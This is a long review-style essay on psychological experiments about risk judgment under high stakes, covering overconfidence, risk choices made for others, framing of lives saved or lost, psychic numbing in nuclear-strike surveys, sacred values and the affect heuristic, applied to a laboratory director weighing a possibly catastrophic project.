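Someone who correctly weighs the harm an error would do may still leave too small a margin of safety if she is overconfident. Suppose an engineer's best guess is that a bridge can carry 100 tonnes, and her errors on such questions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. Each tonne of overestimation does nine times as much harm as a tonne of underestimation. To minimize the expected harm, she should state a figure that has only a 10% chance of being too high, which is about 87 tonnes. If she wrongly believes that her errors have a standard deviation of 5 tonnes, she will state about 94, which halves the margin of safety.

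The psychologists Albert Mannes and Don Moore used this logic in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* (2013). They varied the penalties for guessing too high or too low and measured how far people shifted their estimates. People shifted them less than their actual knowledge warranted, because they were too sure of their original guesses. Mannes and Moore didn't ask people how confident they were, so the result can't come from a misunderstanding of percentages. The study shows that people remain overconfident when errors are penalized, but it doesn't show that the penalties cause the overconfidence.

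Professionals may overcorrect instead. Some of the weather forecasts that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed were biased in the same direction at every level of probability. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that forecasters might prefer wrongly predicting rain to wrongly promising a dry day. If so, the forecasters were overstating the chance of rain to avoid missing it. Scientists could likewise exaggerate a danger if they expect blame for a disaster, or play it down if they expect blame for a delay.

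High stakes are also stressful, and stress may itself affect confidence. Heereman and Walla (2011), in *Stress, Uncertainty and Decision Confidence*, stressed people by overloading them with mental work while they predicted uncertain outcomes. When participants had incomplete information about the probabilities, stress made them more confident in their easiest and hardest predictions, but not in the moderately uncertain ones. When they knew the probabilities fully, stress made them less confident in the moderately uncertain predictions and had no effect on the rest.

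People who build a new technology never fully know the probabilities, so the rise in confidence is the more worrying result. But an effect that appears, vanishes or reverses depending on the condition can easily arise by chance, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Mental overload also differs from the strain of knowing that lives depend on a decision, though people in a laboratory racing to meet a deadline may experience both.

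### From cash and shocks to catastrophe

These experiments support fairly well the claim that higher stakes don't cure overconfidence. The evidence that higher stakes make it worse comes mainly from Sieber's small experiment and some of the stress results. Fear seems to bias people towards comforting answers, but in the one experiment that varied the size of the loss, a larger loss did not clearly increase the bias. High stakes helped mainly when people could check a hasty answer or collect better evidence.

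An exam grade, a month's income and a brief shock are all tiny stakes compared with the survival of humanity, and the effect of raising a 10-pence loss fiftyfold is weak evidence of what happens when the loss is 8 billion lives. The experiments also lasted minutes or hours, and participants worked alone. A laboratory director can spend years on a question and ask hostile experts to attack her answer, which is more like counting the dots than guessing from a flash. But she can also become attached to the project over those years.

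Participants in the shock experiment could not prevent the shock, so they had little to lose by ignoring the danger. A director can redesign or cancel a project, so she has a practical reason to face bad news early. Engelmann and colleagues suggest testing whether wishful thinking shrinks when people can pay to avert the harm. If it does, their results overstate the bias among people who control a dangerous technology, at least while those people still believe they can stop.

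The participants also bore the consequences of their own mistakes, whereas an error about a pathogen or a weapon can kill people who had no part in the decision.

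## Experiments on deciding over other people's money and lives

People who decide for others might be more careful because they would feel responsible for any harm, or less careful because the harm would not happen to them. Researchers have tested this by comparing the risky choices people make for themselves with those they make for someone else.

In most of these experiments, the participants know the odds. They might choose, for example, between a certain £20 and a 40% chance of £50. The results can therefore show how much risk people will accept, but not whether responsibility would make them misjudge a danger whose probability nobody knows.

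### Does responsibility make people careful?

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. On average, people took about as much risk for others as for themselves (g = 0.009, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.11), so any general effect is probably tiny.

That average combines opposite results for different kinds of decision. People took less risk for others than for themselves in medical decisions (g = −0.27) but more in decisions about relationships, such as whether to ask someone out (g = 0.55). Decisions about money showed no overall difference, though people took less risk for others when choosing between losses (g = −0.26) and perhaps slightly more when choosing between gains (g = 0.16).

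The medical choices are the closest to decisions over lives, but the caution people show in them is less reassuring than it looks, because it can mean accepting a treatment as well as refusing one. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney note in *Do we become more cautious for others when large amounts of money* that people choosing for others are more likely to accept a treatment for a painful or deadly illness, and also more likely to refuse a treatment that could itself kill. A researcher whose cure might cause a catastrophe would feel inclined both to use it and to withhold it, and her choice may depend on whether she sees the disease or the cure as the main threat.

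Other reviewers have found slightly different averages. In an earlier review of 28 results, Pavel Atanasov found that people were a little more cautious for others (d = 0.15), mainly when there was something to lose (d = 0.33), according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, found an average difference of only 0.10, according to Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025). But in studies with high-stakes imaginary scenarios, they found differences of 0.66 to 0.78 in the opposite direction.

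Mayiwar looked for such differences among 1,337 working people in Norway, including financial advisers and leaders at a hospital and a local government. Each person chose between a safe and a risky option, usually in a scenario that matched their work, such as a pension investment or a round of layoffs. Some chose for themselves and others for a client or colleague. Across four experiments, whom they chose for made almost no difference. Despite their professional experience, people in all four leaned slightly more towards the risky option when the scenario was worded in terms of losses rather than gains, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a nine-point scale.

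Only five of the 78 results that Batteux and colleagues collected concerned choices for a group, and none of those choices was medical. The medical and relationship choices were all hypothetical, and nearly all the choices about money involved small sums.

### When the sums are larger

According to the cautious-shift account, one of two main accounts in psychology, people take less risk as the stakes for the other person grow because they feel more responsible.

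The empathy-gap account starts from the fact that people choosing for someone else feel that person's hopes and fears less strongly than their own. Most people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same expected value, partly because they dread ending up with nothing. If they feel less of that dread for a stranger, they should gamble more on the stranger's behalf. With losses, people often gamble in the hope of losing nothing, so weaker hope should make them gamble less for others.

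Batteux and colleagues tested these accounts in two experiments. In the first, 120 people made imaginary choices for themselves and for a stranger, always between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value. Half saw amounts from £5 to £100, and the other half saw £50,000 to £1 million. In the second, 276 people saw amounts from either £0.50 to £10 or £2.50 to £50, and some choices affected a real bonus.

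Batteux and colleagues pooled the two experiments and found that people took more risk for others than for themselves when the amounts were large (d = 0.27), but not when they were small. This is the opposite of the pattern in medicine and of what the cautious-shift account predicts.

The result is less certain than the pooled figure suggests. A gamble for £50 counted as large in the second experiment but small in the first. In the first experiment alone, where large sums were more than £50, the size of the sum had no statistically clear effect on how people treated strangers.

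The extra gambling also cost the strangers nothing on average, since both options had the same expected value, and someone who cared only about expected value would have had no reason to prefer either. In the first experiment people gambled in about 34% of their choices for others and 29% of their choices for themselves. The empathy-gap account, which suggests that people choose more rationally for strangers, could explain this difference but not the results for losses. Participants also avoided gambles over losses when choosing for themselves, so the account predicts that they would gamble more for others there too, but Batteux and colleagues found no such increase.

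If an empathy gap operates when billions of lives are at stake, it would push a decision-maker towards counting expected lives, as in the break-even calculation. Her arithmetic would be correct, but if the people at risk are more cautious about their own lives than she is on their behalf, she would expose them to gambles they would refuse.

### Answering to the people affected

People seem to take fewer risks for others when they have to answer for the outcome. In an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann, which Batteux and colleagues describe, people took more risk with someone else's money than with their own, but the difference disappeared when the researchers held them accountable. Eriksen and Kvaløy found that investors took less risk for others than for themselves in a task where the other person received feedback on the investor's choices. In a third study, people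 took more risk for others than for themselves when choosing between gains, but the difference was smaller when their responsibility was high.

Batteux and colleagues found too few such studies to calculate an average effect. Still, the direction is plausible and may help explain why people are cautious with patients but not with money. Batteux and colleagues point out that doctors face lawsuits when treatment goes wrong, while financiers often escape the consequences of bad bets. In *Self-other differences in decision making under risk*, researchers at East China Normal University also linked caution to responsibility. In their two studies, people chose sure gains more often for others than for themselves, perhaps because they can take credit for a sure gain. This contradicts Batteux and colleagues' finding that people gamble more over gains when choosing for others.

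Accountability makes people less willing to take risks, which isn't always an improvement. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may withhold a treatment that most patients would want. People who have to answer to an audience may also take whatever risks it favours. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British members of parliament and British and American government employees. They became more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear country when the public supported it.

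Extinction risks pose a further problem. An investor who loses a client's savings will have to face the client, but if a project kills everyone, nobody will be left to blame the person who launched it, so any pressure from the people at risk has to come beforehand.

### Six lives or six billion

The best-known experiment on gambling with lives is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. As Shimizu and Udagawa (2011) describe it in *A re-examination of the effect of contextual group size on people’s attitude*, a deadly disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between two plans. Plan A will save 200 people. Plan B is a gamble that will save everyone one time in three and otherwise save nobody. In this gain frame, which describes the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose Plan A and 28% chose Plan B.

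Other participants read the same plans in a loss frame. Under Plan A, 400 people will die. Under Plan B, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. This time, 78% chose Plan B. In both versions, each plan saves 200 people on average, so only the wording can explain the change.

In a 2001 experiment, X. T. Wang and colleagues varied the number of people at risk. When it was 6 billion, roughly the world's population at the time, 36% of students gambled in the gain frame and 66% in the loss frame. When it was only six, 70% gambled in each frame.

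Wang argues that a group of six makes people think of a family, whose members should live or die together, so the gamble appeals to them however the question is worded. With a crowd of strangers, people have no such guide, so they rely on the wording.

Each of these percentages comes from only 50 students. The framing effect with 6 billion lives at stake was 30 points, but the true effect could easily be anywhere from 11 to 49. With six lives at stake, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 18 points.

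Shimizu and Udagawa repeated the experiment with larger and more varied samples in Japan. They asked 1,397 voters the question in face-to-face interviews, but almost a third did not answer. They then ran a web experiment with 1,893 adults. The table shows the percentages who gambled in the web experiment.

| People at risk | Lives saved (gain frame) | Lives lost (loss frame) |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 26.1% | 43.0% |
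| 6,000 | 24.8% | 43.1% |
| 600 | 29.6% | 46.8% |
| 150 | 33.1% | 48.4% |
| 60 | 34.3% | 47.5% |
| 6 | 43.6% | 63.8% |

Both Japanese studies supported Wang's finding that people gamble more for small groups than for large ones, but not the finding that the framing effect disappears for small groups. With six lives at stake, the effect was still 20 points in the web experiment and 11 points in the interviews, though the latter fell just short of statistical significance. In *How can group experience influence the cue priority?* (2011), Shimizu and Udagawa suggested that the effect disappears only when the number matches a group that people know well, such as a student's family or class. They based this on subgroups of the same web sample, so it needs testing on a new sample.

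In the web experiment, people responded almost identically to 6,000 and 60,000 lives. Wang's students gambled with 6 billion lives about as often as students in his 1995 study had gambled with 6,000 (41% in the gain frame and 61% in the loss frame). Two-thirds of the students in the loss frame gambled with the 6 billion. But only the larger gamble risks extinction. Plan A leaves 2 billion survivors who could rebuild, while Plan B has a two-thirds chance of ending the human race. Anyone who cares about future generations, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*, therefore has a strong reason to choose Plan A.

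People may also gamble differently with lives than with money. They usually take more risks when little money is at stake, which economists call the peanuts effect. In *Is human life worth peanuts?*, Shimizu and Udagawa (2018) found something closer to the opposite for lives, with people taking the most risk for those they presumably valued most. In the gain frame, 28% gambled for 600 strangers, 37% for six strangers and 42% for a family of six. In the loss frame, the figures were 41%, 52% and 60%. Perhaps people couldn't bear to choose a plan that would certainly kill four members of a family.

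### Saving billions or preventing billions of deaths

"We will save billions" describes a gain, and "billions will die unless we act" describes a loss. If people respond to these statements as they do to the disease problem, the first should make them prefer a modest but certain rescue, and the second should make them more willing to gamble. With 6 billion lives at stake, changing the wording from a gain to a loss nearly doubled the share of Wang's students who gambled.

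Suppose a slow, safe research programme would certainly save 2 billion of 6 billion people, while a fast one has a one-third chance of saving all 6 billion. A laboratory director who thinks about the 2 billion she can save will probably choose the slow programme. If she thinks about the 4 billion who would die under the slow programme, the fast one becomes more attractive, though she believes the same facts.

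Engelmann and colleagues found that the prospect of a loss also makes people lean towards comforting answers. Talk of impending death might therefore both raise the risk people will accept and lower their estimate of it, but neither line of research tested the two effects together.

In the disease problem, everyone at risk will die if nobody acts. A new technology can also kill people who would otherwise have lived, a risk the experiment leaves out. Anyone who says that billions will die unless we act is claiming that the real situation resembles the disease problem, which may or may not be true. The bias is in choosing differently when only the description has changed, not in being moved by deaths that really will happen.

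### Psychic numbing and nuclear strikes

People's feelings don't keep pace with the number of lives at stake, an effect psychologists call psychic numbing. The first death in a disaster may be shocking, but the difference between 100,000 deaths and 2 million is hard to feel.

Suppose, for illustration, that how bad a disaster feels grows with the square root of the number of deaths. Twenty times as many deaths would then feel only about 4.5 times as bad. In the earlier break-even example, the researcher's risk threshold was 6.25%. If her feelings followed the square root, losing 8 billion lives would weigh only 2.8 times as much as saving 1 billion, and her threshold would rise to about 18%. If she believes that all lives count equally, that threshold would be too high by her own standards, even though she had every probability right.

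In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic and colleagues (2026) looked for numbing in survey experiments with 2,957 Americans. Participants read about a ground war against Iran that the United States expected to win, and chose whether to continue it or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. Depending on the version, the strike would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians, and continuing the war would kill between 100 and 40,000 American soldiers. One version gave no figure for soldiers' deaths and mentioned only political tension and public opposition.

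Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8% when the scenario gave no figure to 50% when 40,000 soldiers would die. For the larger strike, it rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. Even when only 100 soldiers' lives were at stake, more than 20% preferred a nuclear strike. In the version with 2 million deaths, the strike would kill 20,000 civilians for each soldier saved.

Across all versions, 31.6% supported the strike that would kill 100,000 people and 27.6% supported the one that would kill 2 million. A twentyfold increase in deaths lowered support by only four percentage points. Numbing would explain this, but so would firm principles, because the number of deaths won't sway someone who rejects all nuclear strikes or who thinks a country must protect its soldiers at any cost. The difference in support grew, however, when more soldiers were at risk, and some participants explained that 40,000 soldiers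 seemed a large share of 100,000 civilians but a small share of 2 million.

Slovic and colleagues also found that people cared about getting losses down to zero. More people supported a strike that would cut expected soldier deaths from 8,000 to zero than one that would cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, though each would save 8,000 soldiers. For the same reason, a project that could end a disease may seem to justify more risk than one that could save as many people by reducing a larger problem.

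People who held at least five of eight attitudes that the researchers classed as punitive, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who held one or none. Similar shares of both sides considered their choice virtuous, about 65% of those who supported a strike and about 70% of those who chose to continue the ground war.

### Which options are on the list

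Slovic and colleagues then let everyone choose again between the ground war and both strikes. Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. Many described the smaller strike as the lesser evil.

That rise isn't irrational in itself. A person may consistently prefer the nuclear strike that kills 100,000 people to the ground war, and the ground war to the strike that kills 2 million. She would reject a nuclear strike when the larger one was the only one available, and accept one when the smaller became available.

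By the end, both groups were choosing from the same three options, but 40.0% of those who had started with the larger strike chose a nuclear weapon, compared with 32.2% of those who had started with the smaller one. Each group had about 1,480 people, so a gap of that size is very unlikely to be chance. Considering 2 million deaths first apparently made 100,000 easier to accept. Someone who often imagines a rival destroying the world might likewise become too comfortable with a smaller danger she creates herself.

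Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute (IFSH), studied nuclear choices under more realistic pressure. In their virtual-reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, the participant plays an American president who learns that nuclear missiles are approaching and has 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 million and 45 million people, according to IFSH's web page *15 Minutes to Save the World*. Weiner and Kütt collected data from students at Princeton and policy professionals in Washington in late 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

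In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a repost of a Guardian article, Kütt said that most participants chose an option that escalated the conflict and very few decided not to respond. Weiner said that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. In a seminar summary for the Program on Science and Global Security, the two researchers concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally in such a crisis. They have deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews as *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025).

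The simulation can't show how much of this came from stress and how much from being offered only strikes. A president can always decline to launch, but the advisers' list may leave that option out. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a separate survey experiment in which Weiner tested the effect of the list. More people decided against launching when the list included "don't launch" than when it offered only strikes with different death tolls. The added option tended to draw people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* adds that when the list leaves out restraint, most people choose some form of retaliation, even if they are deeply uneasy about it.

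The percentages in these studies poorly predict what a president would do. The effect of which options are listed is easier to generalize to other decisions, because it doesn't depend on anyone misjudging the danger or caring too little about the victims. Weiner wants advisers to present "don't launch" as prominently as any strike. A laboratory that asks its director to choose between three launch dates similarly leaves out the option of cancelling the project.

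## Experiments on sacred values

Anyone who uses a break-even calculation accepts that a large enough benefit can justify a given harm. Many people refuse to reason this way about certain things, saying, for example, that no sum of money could justify letting a child die.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important and so refuses to compare with ordinary goods. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) uses the term "protected values" instead, and traces them to rules about what a person may do, whatever the results. Researchers usually identify such values by asking people about an action, such as causing the extinction of a fish species. Some people don't object to the action, and others would accept it for a great enough benefit. Those who say it is unacceptable "no matter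 how great the benefits" have a protected value.

Infinite values are hard to use in risk calculations. If the researcher in the break-even example thought killing people was infinitely bad, her risk threshold would be zero, so she could not run any project that might kill someone. If she also thought saving people was infinitely good, she would have to subtract one infinity from another, which has no defined answer. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note that people with protected values seem to act as if those values had infinite worth, but doubt that infinite worth is a coherent idea.

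### The hospital director

Tetlock and colleagues asked 228 people to judge a hospital director named Robert. In one version, he can save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a new liver, but the transplant will cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and doctors' salaries. Psychologists call this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. Participants learned what Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. Tetlock and colleagues combined the participants' ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

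People's average anger score was 1.5 when Robert quickly chose to save Johnny and 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought. They held his hesitation against him even though he had done what they wanted. Anger was highest, at 5.7, when he thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital.

In another version, Robert had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. People were angrier when he decided quickly (4.4) than when he took his time (3.2), whichever boy he saved. When both options involve a sacred value, people seem to take long deliberation as a sign of respect.

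Many decisions about dangerous technology can be described as trading lives against lives or lives against money. A year of safety testing costs a laboratory money, but patients waiting for a cure may also die during the delay. People may admire the laboratory's director for taking a long time over the choice if she presents it as lives against lives, but resent her for considering it at all if she presents it as lives against money. Any company that announced what chance of mass death it would accept in return for its profits could expect fury, so companies have a reason not to calculate that number, or at least not to publish it.

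Not everyone finds the same trades offensive. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked members of student political groups about buying and selling things like votes, organs and the right to adopt a child. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded. There were only 12 libertarians, but the result suggests that a laboratory's staff could calmly discuss odds that would horrify people outside it.

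Hanselmann and Tanner proposed in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that a sacred value can also make a decision easier, even when the choice stirs up unpleasant feelings, and they found this in two experiments. That could be a problem if the facts are uncertain, because someone who finds a decision easy has little reason to look for more evidence.

### Whether the numbers still matter

If someone considers an act simply forbidden, the number of victims should make little difference to their judgment of it. Psychologists call this quantity insensitivity, and it would be alarming in someone whose project might kill either a thousand people or a billion.

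*Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* (Bartels and Medin, 2007) reports an experiment with 74 students. In one problem, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening the dam for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 other species downstream. Half the students were asked for the largest number of species they would sacrifice to save the 20. The more protected values these students held, the lower the numbers they gave (a correlation of −0.57). Some people asked this question won't sacrifice even one species.

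The other students answered yes or no to whether they would open the dam if it killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. In this group, students with more protected values accepted larger losses (a correlation of 0.38). Bartels and Medin suggest that the first format focuses people on whether they should act at all, and the second on the balance of gains and losses.

The scoring makes the second result hard to interpret. A student who said yes every time counted as highly sensitive to quantity, though she may have been determined to open the dam whatever the number. Still, such a complete reversal suggests that quantity insensitivity depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Such insensitivity also isn't typical of moral judgment. People generally judge greater wrongs more harshly, and condemn a serial killer more than someone who has murdered once (Rottman and Young, 2019).

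### Doing harm and allowing it

People often judge a harmful act to be worse than a failure to act that does the same harm. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (1991), Spranca, Minsk and Baron found this even when the intentions were also the same, and named it omission bias.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, measured how much harm people would cause to prevent greater harm. In one problem, an epidemic will kill 1,000 children, and a vaccine would prevent those deaths but kill 100 other children. Participants were asked how many deaths from the vaccine they would accept. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would accept up to 999. Across eight problems, the 63 participants would on average cause only about 40 to 50 harms to prevent 100. Those with more protected values tended to accept fewer (a correlation of −0.35).

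Omission bias favours caution about a dangerous technology. A person who has it would reject some projects that would save more people than they would kill. Whether that is an error depends on one's ethics. In *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* (2025), Baron takes utilitarianism as the standard of rational moral judgment, which makes refusing the vaccine a mistake. Someone who believes that killing a child is worse than failing to save one can refuse the vaccine without misjudging any facts.

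Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found the opposite pattern. They gave 78 students four environmental problems modelled on the disease problem, except that one option was to act and the other was to do nothing. Sometimes acting had a certain result and doing nothing was a gamble, and sometimes the reverse. Both options had the same expected result.

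The 31 students with many protected values chose to act 66% of the time, compared with 45% for the 21 students with few. Whether the wording emphasised gains or losses strongly affected students with few protected values. When it emphasised gains, they chose to act 69% of the time if acting had a certain result, but only 13% if acting was a gamble. When it emphasised losses, the figures were 31% and 69%. Students with many protected values chose to act more often than not in all four conditions, with rates between 56% and 80%.

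That is partly reassuring, since people with firm values may be harder to manipulate with talk of billions saved or lost. But these students also tended to act whether or not acting was a gamble. Many explained their choices by saying they had a duty to help.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Baron and Leshner asked whether people would ever accept causing a certain harm, which identified those who held a prohibition. Tanner and Medin counted students as having a protected value if they agreed that people should do something "no matter how small the benefits". That question identifies people who feel obliged to act, so it isn't surprising that they acted. Their sample was also small. Each condition had, on average, fewer than ten students with many protected values, so the study could easily have missed a modest framing effect.

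### When a better offer makes people angrier

Economists expect people to become more willing to accept a deal as its terms improve. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested this with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises they were asked about. Some, including 46% of the settlers, also said that no benefit to their people could ever justify accepting them.

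Each person considered one of three hypothetical peace deals, chosen at random. In one survey, some settlers read that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank in return for peace. Others read the same deal plus a payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third version had no payment, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

The added benefit reduced opposition among people who did not regard the issue as sacred, but increased both anger and support for violent resistance among those who did. This is known as the backfire effect. Non-monetary benefits also backfired, including, in some of the surveys, a life free from war and terrorism.

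A symbolic concession from the other side had the opposite effect. Among people with sacred values, it cut students' odds of feeling intense anger by about half and settlers' odds of strongly supporting violence by three-quarters. But it did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work.

Because Ginges and colleagues assigned the deals at random, the deals must have caused the differences in anger. But people who held sacred values may have differed from the others in many other ways, since those values weren't assigned. People who rejected the billion dollars also gave up no real money, because the offer was imaginary.

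People can treat a technology as sacred too. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a similar study of Iran's nuclear programme, in which people who considered the programme sacred were angrier about a deal, and supported it less, when it included a $40 billion payment. If a laboratory's staff felt that way about their mission, a government's offer to pay them for a pause might harden their resistance. They might respond better if a rival laboratory agreed to give up something it cared about just as much. Nobody seems to have tested this.

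### Unfair procedures and right outcomes

People who are sure of the right outcome may not care much about procedures such as safety reviews. The psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral conviction, the feeling that one's view on an issue reflects a basic belief about right and wrong. She measures it with questions such as how much people's feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs. Moral conviction varies in degree and, unlike a sacred value, doesn't require refusing to make trade-offs.

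Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, review an experiment in which people read about a defendant's death. Half learned that the state had executed him after a fair trial, and half that a vigilante had killed him before the trial began. When his guilt was uncertain, people thought his death was fairer if he had been tried. When they believed he was guilty, they thought his death was equally fair with or without a trial, and when they believed he was innocent, they thought it was equally unfair.

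In another study, a group divided a donation to a charity that either shared or opposed the participants' position on abortion. Only some participants had a say in the decision, and all of them recognised that having a say was fairer. But those with strong moral convictions about abortion judged the fairness of the choice only by which side the charity was on, whether or not they'd had a say. Moral conviction may also affect honesty. In a third experiment, people who had read about a legal decision that violated their convictions were more likely to steal the researchers' pen.

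These results are relevant to a founder's willingness to bypass checks, but participants mostly judged other people's procedures rather than evading their own. The vigilante experiment also does not separate moral conviction from certainty about the facts. A trial partly serves to establish who is guilty, so it seems less necessary to people who already know. A director who dismisses a safety review may likewise just be overconfident. Moral conviction might contribute to that overconfidence, since people with stronger convictions are more likely to regard their opinions as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50 across 21 issues).

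The same independence can protect the public. Skitka and colleagues report that people with strong moral convictions also resist pressure from authorities and majorities. An engineer convinced that a launch is wrong will be harder to silence than one who only has doubts.

### Saving humanity or not endangering it

Suppose the researcher in the break-even example treats saving humanity as a sacred value. She sees a regulator who asks for a year of tests as abandoning people who could have lived. She sees a committee that compares the project's benefits with its costs as putting a price on those people, and this offends her as much as the hospital director offended Tetlock's participants. If the government offers her money to wait, she becomes angrier.

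Her colleague's sacred value is never to endanger people without their consent. The same committee offends him by asking what chance of killing 8 billion people would be acceptable. He would reject the project even if that chance were one in a million, when it would kill 8,000 people in expectation and save 500 million. He is at least as rigid as she is, but in his case holding a value sacred leads him to reject the gamble.

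Absolute values against causing harm, like the colleague's, are probably more common than absolute values against failing to prevent it. In *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* (2009), Baron and Ritov argue that few people hold the second kind, because a duty to prevent every harm of some kind could oblige them to do an infinite amount, whereas obeying a rule like "never kill" takes no effort. This is weak evidence about founders, though, since someone with an unusual sense of duty to rescue humanity is more likely than most to start a project that promises to do so.

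Even the researcher has a reason for caution, because her project might destroy the humanity she wants to save. Her choice is therefore more like choosing between the two dying boys than between Johnny and the money. If she sees it that way, careful deliberation should feel like part of her duty. She is more likely to resent deliberating if she thinks of the project only as a rescue.

### How easily absolute values give way

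Baron and Leshner suspected that many people call a value absolute without thinking of any exceptions, so they asked people to imagine a benefit that would justify each forbidden act. In the experiment that included the vaccine problem, participants were asked to reconsider some of their answers this way. The share of those values they called absolute fell from 48% to 34%, while the share for the other values hardly changed.

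Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". In another experiment, 49 people considered genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms ranging from stomach aches to the extinction of several species. When people said a harm was unacceptable at any probability, they still approved the wheat in 43% of cases if the benefit was certain and the chance of that harm was one in 10 million. They approved it in about 8% of cases if the chance was one in ten.

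*Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) gives a reason to expect this to happen more as the stakes rise, which is that nobody has enough resources to give every sacred cause unlimited support. According to the abstract, most of the research has involved low stakes. The settlers and refugees are a partial exception, because the hypothetical deals concerned their own homes and land. Large offers only made the absolutists among them more hostile. But Ginges and colleagues offered people an inducement to give way, while Baron and Leshner asked people to think of their own exceptions, which may provoke less resistance. Asking a director what evidence would make her cancel the project might therefore be more useful than offering her something for cancelling it.

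Absolute rules against causing harm may also fail when people treat a small risk as zero. People who approved the wheat despite their rule may have done this with a risk of one in 10 million. Someone who refuses to take any real risk with other people's lives can still go ahead if she persuades herself that the risk is negligible. A strict threshold would then give her a stronger motive to underestimate the danger, much as Koessler and colleagues warned about thresholds that companies fix in advance.

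These experiments can't show whether sacred values distort risk judgment, because they measure which trades people accept and how angry they become, but seldom how likely people think a harm is. In the wheat experiment, Baron and Leshner supplied the probabilities and told participants to imagine that they came from the most objective source possible. They came closest to measuring a factual belief in a study of government budget cuts. When two protected values conflicted, people said that such choices "can always be avoided" in 23% of cases, compared with 12% when neither value was protected. A director who insists that speed and safety never conflict makes the same kind of claim, which may be false. Other experiments have directly tested whether moral views distort factual beliefs more generally.

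## Experiments on whether a good cause looks safer than it is

A large benefit can justify accepting more risk, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. Several experiments suggest that people often treat it as evidence anyway.

### One feeling behind two judgments

People who rate a technology as risky usually rate it as less beneficial too, a pattern that has puzzled researchers since the 1970s. In reality, risk and benefit often go together. People abandon dangerous technologies that aren't useful, so the riskier ones still in use should tend to be beneficial.

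The affect heuristic is one explanation. Judging how risky nuclear power is would take a lot of work, so a person relies on her overall feeling about it instead. She uses the same feeling to judge how useful it is, so the more she likes nuclear power, the more useful and safe she will judge it to be. Praising its benefits should therefore make it seem safer, even to people who have learned nothing new about its dangers.

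The psychologist Melissa Finucane and her colleagues tested this prediction in 2000. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 776 Americans and 776 Britons in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022). Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each text covered only risk or only benefit, and the table shows what happened to the other rating.

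| Text described | Other rating | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |

Three of the four predictions held, but people who read that a technology had low benefits did not then see it as riskier, although they did see it as less useful. The original results seem to show the same pattern. Efendic and colleagues suggest that reading about low benefits may stir little feeling, or that people know useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

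The replication also found correlations of −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with −0.74 in the original. Each correlation comes from just 12 data points, one for each kind of text about each technology, and measures how consistently the two ratings moved in opposite directions across those points, not across individual people. The change of 0.62 points is a better guide to how much safer a technology looks after people read about its benefits.

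Even a small shift in the estimated risk can change the decision near the threshold, because the benefit counts twice if it both raises the threshold and lowers the estimate. In the break-even example, the researcher's threshold rose from 6.25% to 12.5% when her project had a 50% chance of saving 2 billion people instead of 1 billion. Suppose the true danger is 14%, so she should still stop. If the larger benefit also lowers her estimate to 12%, she will go ahead with a project that, on average, kills 120 million more people than it saves.

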